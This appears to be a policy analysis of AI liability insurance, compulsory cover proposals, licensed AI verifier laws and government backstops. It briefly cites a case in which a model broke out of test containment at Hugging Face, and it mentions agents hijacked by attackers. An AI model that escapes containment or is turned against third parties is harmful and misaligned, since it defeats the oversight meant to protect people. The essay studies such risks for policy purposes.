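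Testing is more useful for insuring AI errors than for insuring against cyberattacks. An attacker needs only one way into a network, and a security test can miss it. A chatbot's ordinary mistakes are frequent enough to count, and an insurer can repeat the test after every update. Trout notes that many AI failures don't involve an intelligent opponent who changes tactics. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that, in theory, this could make AI errors easier to predict, and that insurers have sold narrow performance guarantees for years. They doubt that the same method will work for broader safety harms or for systems that change quickly. Testing also works less well for agents that attackers can hijack, because the problem then resembles ordinary hacking.

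AI is harder to insure because it changes so quickly that past losses soon become a poor guide. The threats that cyber insurers cover are also moving faster. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use by attackers has fallen from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026, according to an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that CSIS cites. Insurers that ask customers once a year how quickly they install updates therefore learn little about whether those customers were protected at a given time.

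There is also less agreement about which precautions to require for AI. Cyber insurers eventually settled on multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which Trout takes as proof that lasting precautions can be found in a fast-moving field. For AI, Schwarcz and Wolff see only broad ideas such as audits and adversarial testing. They also point out that most cyber losses now fall under one specialised type of policy, whereas AI losses are spread across many. An underwriter who mostly insures accountants may see one AI claim a year and never develop expertise in them.

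When many policyholders use the same AI models, their losses are more likely to happen together, but insurers also have fewer systems to check. One insurance start-up found that its customers who used Google Workspace, an office software suite, had the fewest cyber incidents. The software may not be the only reason, since newer firms with simpler systems may be more likely to choose it. Still, a provider that turns on a protection for all its customers, as an AI vendor also could, may improve security more than thousands of insurance questionnaires.

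### Would better verification have been enough?

CSIS accepts most of Schwarcz and Wolff's account but draws a more hopeful lesson from it. It argues that cyber underwriters never had tools to see inside customers' systems, never systematically pooled their incident data, and never agreed on auditable standards, so they could price risk without making customers reduce it. CSIS wants governments to help build all three for AI from the start, along with the incident database it proposes. Schwarcz and Wolff also want mandatory reporting, but they trust regulators more than insurers.

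Cyber insurers' tools for assessing customers' security have improved. Some insurers now scan customers' systems continuously or get security data directly from cloud providers such as Google and Microsoft. Outside scans give only a partial view, but data from a cloud provider can show whether a customer has turned on multi-factor authentication.

Ning's results are a more serious problem for the CSIS argument. Outside security scores were available between 2019 and 2022 and predicted incidents, but the insurers in the study relied more on what customers said about themselves. The insurers had some good reasons, since usually only large ones could get the scores, and vendors sometimes revised the scores after an incident, which made them look more predictive than they were. But the results also fit Schwarcz and Wolff's explanation that an insurer that checks closely may lose customers to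 one that doesn't.

AI insurers already differ in how closely they check customers. AIUC tests vendors every quarter, while Testudo promises fast quotes without long audits. A verification tool would have to be quick and cheap enough for Testudo to use, or customers would need a reason to prefer the slower insurer. Cyber insurers became strict about security only after ransomware claims had used up about three-quarters of a typical large insurer's premiums, and AI insurers have not yet had a year of comparable losses.

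## Laws and proposals on compulsory AI insurance and licensed verifiers

An AI insurer that checks its customers closely can lose them to one that doesn't, and many businesses buy no AI cover at all. Requiring businesses to buy cover would address the second problem but not the first. The requirement could come from a statute, a client's contract, a lender or a licence.

### Who could require AI cover

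No American state appears to require businesses to insure their use of AI. Self-driving cars come closest, because nearly every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, whether a person or software is driving. In Britain, according to CSIS, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes manufacturers strictly liable for cars in self-driving mode, so an injured person doesn't have to prove fault.

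State legislators have focused more on widening liability. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes several bills on chatbots for children. Under one, a child could sue only after suffering actual harm, but the state attorney general could impose a penalty even if nobody was harmed. Bills like this give companies more reason to want cover, but they also make insurers more likely to exclude the risk.

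Customers can require AI cover without a new law, since businesses often refuse to work with uninsured suppliers. But nobody seems to have counted the contracts that ask for it, and a supplier can meet a standard insurance clause with a policy that excludes AI. An office that hired the restaurant to cater lunches would have to ask for a policy without the CG 40 47 exclusion, then read the endorsements to check.

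After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion, insurers cut back terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Bank loans often required that cover, so major construction projects stalled until the government stepped in, as Trout recounts. Lenders don't seem to be asking for AI cover yet.

A licence can also require insurance. Nuclear operators must be insured to run a reactor, and contractors often have to show that they can pay for the harm they cause. A state could extend a contractor's licence conditions to AI. Until it does, a contractor whose policy excludes generative AI can probably still meet the conditions.

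### Two proposals for developers

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes a statute requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). Insurers would then be putting their own money behind judgments about safety. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. The insurer would examine the developer, using its own specialists or an outside firm, and could require it to fix problems as a condition of cover. The developer would remain fully liable for harm.

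A developer's premium would depend on what an insurer can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer releases its models. Insurers charge extra when they can't tell how risky a customer is, so a developer could lower its premium by letting evaluators see more.

Weil argues that insurance can keep up with changes in AI because some existing policies already adjust. Insurers price workers' compensation on an employer's estimated payroll and correct the premium at the end of the year. Weil's proposed AI policy would also last a year and would cover the developer's whole business. A big new training run would trigger a new review, as would a decision to release a model's weights, which lets anyone download and run the model.

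Trout would impose a narrower duty, limited to catastrophes.

| | Weil | Trout |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | AI developers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Against what | Liability for harm that private insurers can afford | Named catastrophes that insurers usually exclude, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
| Minimum cover | For the government to set | About $2 billion or more |
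| Who may sell it | Insurers that meet solvency and conduct rules | Highly rated insurers, preferably a mutual, and no pure captives |

Weil and Trout disagree about which risks insurers handle well. Weil trusts premiums only for harms that are reasonably likely, because a catastrophe could leave the insurer, like the company it insures, unable to pay damages. Trout thinks lawsuits and competition already discourage most ordinary harms, and that insurers study a rare disaster closely only when they stand to lose a great deal from it.

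The size of the disaster settles part of this disagreement. A $2 billion loss would hurt a group of insurers without ruining it. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, 8,000 times as much, and neither proposal assumes that private insurers could pay for that. For harm on this scale, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses. He also argues that the precautions against insurable losses, such as containing a model securely during tests, are mostly the same ones that prevent catastrophes. He cites OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, where containment failed.

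### Whether anyone would sell the cover

Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit a year. A developer would pay $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of cover, while typical cyber insurance with the same limit would cost $150,000 to $1.5 million. Trout expects hardly anyone to sell more than about $500 million of cover at any price.

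Weil argues that a developer that can't afford its premium should slow down or change course. This makes sense when the premium reflects the developer's own risk, but if insurers refuse everyone because the risk is unfamiliar, a careful developer would have to stop along with a careless one. Trout calls halting AI for lack of insurance a pyrrhic victory.

He offers two remedies. Developers could form a mutual insurer that borrows their engineers, as the nuclear industry does, and whose board no single member controls. American law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, though a mutual still couldn't arbitrarily exclude a rival. If the developers failed to cooperate, regulators could require insurers to cover them jointly through a joint underwriting association, which would probably cost more.

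A mutual with five members can't spread a loss very far. If one member makes a full $2 billion claim, the five pay an average of $400 million each through past or future premiums. The main benefit is that each developer gains a reason to inspect the others. These inspections may be awkward, because the engineers on loan would come from the inspected developer's competitors.

Trout would exclude pure captives because they bring in no outsider who could object to the parent company's practices. Captives would also let Google or Microsoft satisfy the law with its own money, while a smaller rival would have to find an insurer. Trout also favours strict liability for catastrophes. When victims must prove negligence, courts often compare the defendant with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer covering every developer could save money by keeping the industry's standards low.

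Trout works for AIUC, but his conclusion doesn't obviously benefit the company, which would probably gain more customers from the broad mandate he opposes.

### If thousands of deployers had to insure

Trout's example of a bad law would require many developers and deployers to buy modest cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for the new customers, exclude catastrophes where the law allowed, and wait for claims data instead of studying the risk first. People in the industry told him that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. A restaurant's policy, by comparison, might have a limit of $1 million.

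If a state made 20,000 restaurants with chatbots buy a separate AI policy for $500 a year, they would pay $10 million a year in total. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a $90,000 allergy claim, insurers should expect to pay out $1.8 million. Competition might lower the price, but selling and administering 20,000 small policies would still use up much of the money, so insuring the chatbots' vendor would be cheaper.

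The better argument for requiring deployers to carry insurance is that it helps injured people get compensated. A diner who wins $90,000 from a bankrupt restaurant may collect nothing, whereas an insurer would pay. A state could achieve much of this without a separate policy by making general liability insurers offer to remove the AI exclusion for a stated price. Owners could still decline, so some diners would remain unprotected.

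A flat requirement could price out small firms, so Trout suggests scaling the required cover with a developer's activity. The same principle would exempt a café whose chatbot only gives opening hours.

Deployers might also buy the cheapest policy that satisfies the law. That policy could exclude the most likely losses or come from an insurer too weak to pay. A mandate therefore has to specify what a policy may not exclude and how financially strong the insurer must be. Even then, the insurer would not have to check the chatbot. As with compulsory car insurance, some buyers might become less careful once insured.

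### What the verifier laws provide

Several legislatures have chosen to license AI verifiers but not to legislate on insurance. The idea draws on the scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", in which AI developers pay private regulators that the government licenses. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the CSIS paper, has turned a related proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball into model legislation.

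The main texts are two laws, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) and California's *SB 813* (2026, reproduced by GovBuddy), and one bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*.

| | Connecticut | California | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted; takes effect in October 2027 and ends in March 2031 | Enacted in September 2026; rules due by January 2028 | Bill, still in a House committee in late May 2026 |
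| Who approves verifiers | Department of Consumer Protection, at most five | Government Operations Agency | Attorney general |
| Must AI companies use one? | No | No | No |
| Effect of verification in an injury lawsuit | The defendant may show it as evidence | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | The court presumes that the defendant isn't liable |

Suppose a verifier has approved the restaurant's chatbot for allergy questions. The owner carelessly gives it an old allergen list, and the diner eats the pesto and sues. In Connecticut, the restaurant could show the jury the approval, and the jury would decide how much weight to give it. The restaurant couldn't use the approval as a defense against the state's attorney general. California would treat a qualifying audit similarly in the diner's case.

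Under Ohio's bill, the diner would be at a disadvantage. She would need clear and convincing evidence, a tougher standard than the usual one in civil cases, that the owner had committed one of a fixed set of wrongs and that this caused her injury. These wrongs include reckless conduct, hiding a newly discovered risk from the verifier and breaking a promise to it, but not ordinary carelessness. The diner could win if the owner had promised the verifier to keep the list up to date. Otherwise the restaurant might avoid liability in a case it would lose today.

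Under Ohio's presumption, insurers would probably charge verified customers less even if verification prevented no injuries, because those customers would win more lawsuits. The discount would therefore be weak evidence that verified products were safer. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the bill to affect very few cases at first. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page, the House technology committee heard the bill twice in March 2026, and a Fathom representative spoke in favour.

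The March 2025 version of California's bill would have granted civil immunity for harm caused by AI with a private certificate, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Weil wrote in July 2026 that the bill had failed, but the legislature passed a version without immunity and the governor signed it on September 9.

These laws leave much of the standard-setting to the verifiers. Under Connecticut's act, each applicant proposes the harms it will look for, the level of risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. This differs from Fathom's description of the programme as checking products against the state's safety standards. Ohio's bill would give verifiers a similar role. It would also let them change their tests as soon as they notified the attorney general, who would have six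 months to object. Tests could therefore keep up with new models, but a weak one could be in use for half a year.

Ohio's proposal would require the attorney general to revoke a verifier's licence if a product it approved caused a material harm of the kind it checked for, unless the public interest required giving the verifier a chance to fix the problem. If 10,000 restaurants used one approved chatbot and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of injuring a diner, there would be about ten injuries a year. Even a good verifier would then face revocation every year, so it might avoid popular products. In Connecticut, a harm counts against the verifier only if it reveals a material deficiency in the verifier's methods.

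Connecticut must evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the law takes effect. The department must first approve verifiers, who must then approve products, so there may be few injuries or lawsuits to study by then.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers.

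### Who hires the referee

Under all these schemes, the company seeking approval would usually choose and pay the verifier. Weil expects verifiers to grade leniently to keep their customers, as credit rating agencies did before 2008. A liability shield makes this worse because it gives developers little reason to do more than the shield requires.

Supporters reply that the state can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence. California's criteria also rule out fees that depend on the result. Neither safeguard is complete, because a developer can pay a fixed fee this year and hire a more lenient verifier next year, and the state can't recognise a lenient verifier unless its own staff can judge the technical work. Weil points out that a government with such staff would have less need for private verifiers.

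Supporters also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products for a fee paid by the manufacturers. Weil answers that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894. They needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned. He thinks the manufacturers' fees do little harm today because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it could burn, so they want strict tests. That reason doesn't apply when an AI system attacks the computers of people who didn't buy it.

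By that argument, the conflict of interest is worst for developers of the most powerful models. The restaurant's chatbot falls in between. The owner buys it and the diner gets hurt, but the owner loses a customer if a diner is poisoned, and so has some reason to prefer a strict verifier.

Developers would also choose their insurers, which creates a similar problem. Weil expects insurers that charge too little to lose money on claims. Cyber insurers did lose money, but only after years of competing by shortening their questionnaires. Trout's single mutual could be strict because developers would have no other insurer, but they would also have no alternative if it made a bad rule. A more modest change would be for insurers to choose the licensed verifiers, which Weil's plan would allow.

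### Government backstops

The Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 American law on nuclear liability, divides the cost of an accident into layers. The operator's insurance pays first. If that runs out, the operators of all licensed reactors must each pay. The law caps liability at the sum of these layers, so Congress would have to decide what to do about any further loss.

Weil suggests similar sharing among AI developers. Suppose there are five, each with $2 billion of insurance and a duty to pay up to $3 billion after an accident at any of them. If one developer with $10 billion in assets causes $20 billion of harm, its insurer pays $2 billion and the five developers pay $15 billion, so victims receive $17 billion. If that developer had no insurance and the others owed nothing, victims could collect at most $10 billion.

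But if the law also capped liability, as the nuclear law does, the careless developer would lose $3 billion instead of everything it owned, and its four rivals would each lose $3 billion for an accident they didn't cause. Sharing losses therefore makes AI safer only if the developers can inspect one another well enough to make up for each one's weaker incentive to be careful.

The government can also cover a layer of losses itself. After the 2001 terrorist attacks, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the cost of extreme attacks, up to a total of $100 billion a year. CSIS wants Congress to design a layered backstop for AI disasters that hit many companies at once, but to delay it until an incident database shows how large it should be.

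A backstop can lead a company to take less care because it expects the government to pay, which Trout calls charity hazard. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. It has $2 billion of insurance at a risk-based price and $4 billion of other assets that victims could claim. A precaution that halves the risk costs $2.5 million a year.

| Who pays above $2 billion | What the precaution saves the developer each year | Does it pay for the precaution? |
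|---|---|---|
| The developer, until its $4 billion runs out | $3 million | Yes |
| The government, free of charge | $1 million | No |
| The government, for a risk-based fee | $5 million | Yes |

A flat fee would encourage precaution no more than a free backstop would, because taking precautions wouldn't reduce the fee. Trout cites the federal oil spill fund as an example, since its main income is a fixed tax on each barrel. A risk-based fee works best, but somebody has to judge the risk. The government could use the private insurer's judgment by charging a multiple of its premium for the first $2 billion of coverage.

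The table shows that a free government backstop can lead a developer to skip a worthwhile precaution, even in a year when no disaster happens. CSIS is therefore not quite right to argue that its backstop would cost nothing if the private market covers AI without trouble, since the government would never have to pay.

### China's use of insurance to speed adoption

China's government is trying to increase the supply of insurance. On March 2, 2026, four agencies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. Their priorities include AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. The guidelines call for a national system of reserves to support specialised policies, with pilots in the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern Greater Bay Area. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells a policy for generative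 AI that covers claims over intellectual property, likeness and reputation.

CSIS presents this as a deliberate contrast with American insurers' exclusions. It reports that premiums for technology insurance in China grew about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for insurance as a whole. That growth came before the guidelines and covers many technologies besides AI, so it doesn't show that the guidelines work. The measures CSIS describes also concern the amount of cover, not the precautions customers must take to get it. If state-backed reserves absorb the losses and insurers don't require precautions, AI use could spread faster and become less careful.

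### Private rules and public ones

Insurers and verifiers would both write rules that affect people who never chose them. CSIS acknowledges that insurers are not accountable to voters and need not consider any public interest beyond their own losses, but argues that legislatures are slow. Congress debated cyber security from the mid-1990s, but the main laws it passed applied only to particular sectors, while insurers decided what many companies did in practice. This argument is weaker for the years before 2019, when most cyber insurers required very little of their customers. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, which would at least let outsiders see the reasoning, and would hold them liable for false ones.

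Insurers might also lobby to limit their customers' liability, which would save them money without preventing any harm. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. The study is only mildly reassuring, because compulsory AI insurance would give insurers a larger stake than they had then.

Effective private checks could also leave the government with less reason to build its own expertise. Trout acknowledges this risk, but says that private rules often work better when companies fear public ones, and that insurers sometimes test a precaution before a law requires it. So far, states have kept passing public rules. In July 2026, for example, Illinois required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

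Nuclear insurers work alongside federal inspectors who know the reactors well. The staff who approve AI verifiers would need comparable knowledge of AI systems, but legislators have not always funded it. Connecticut's consumer protection department must run its verifier pilot "within available appropriations", so it may have to judge five verifiers' methods without hiring anyone with the expertise to design a test.
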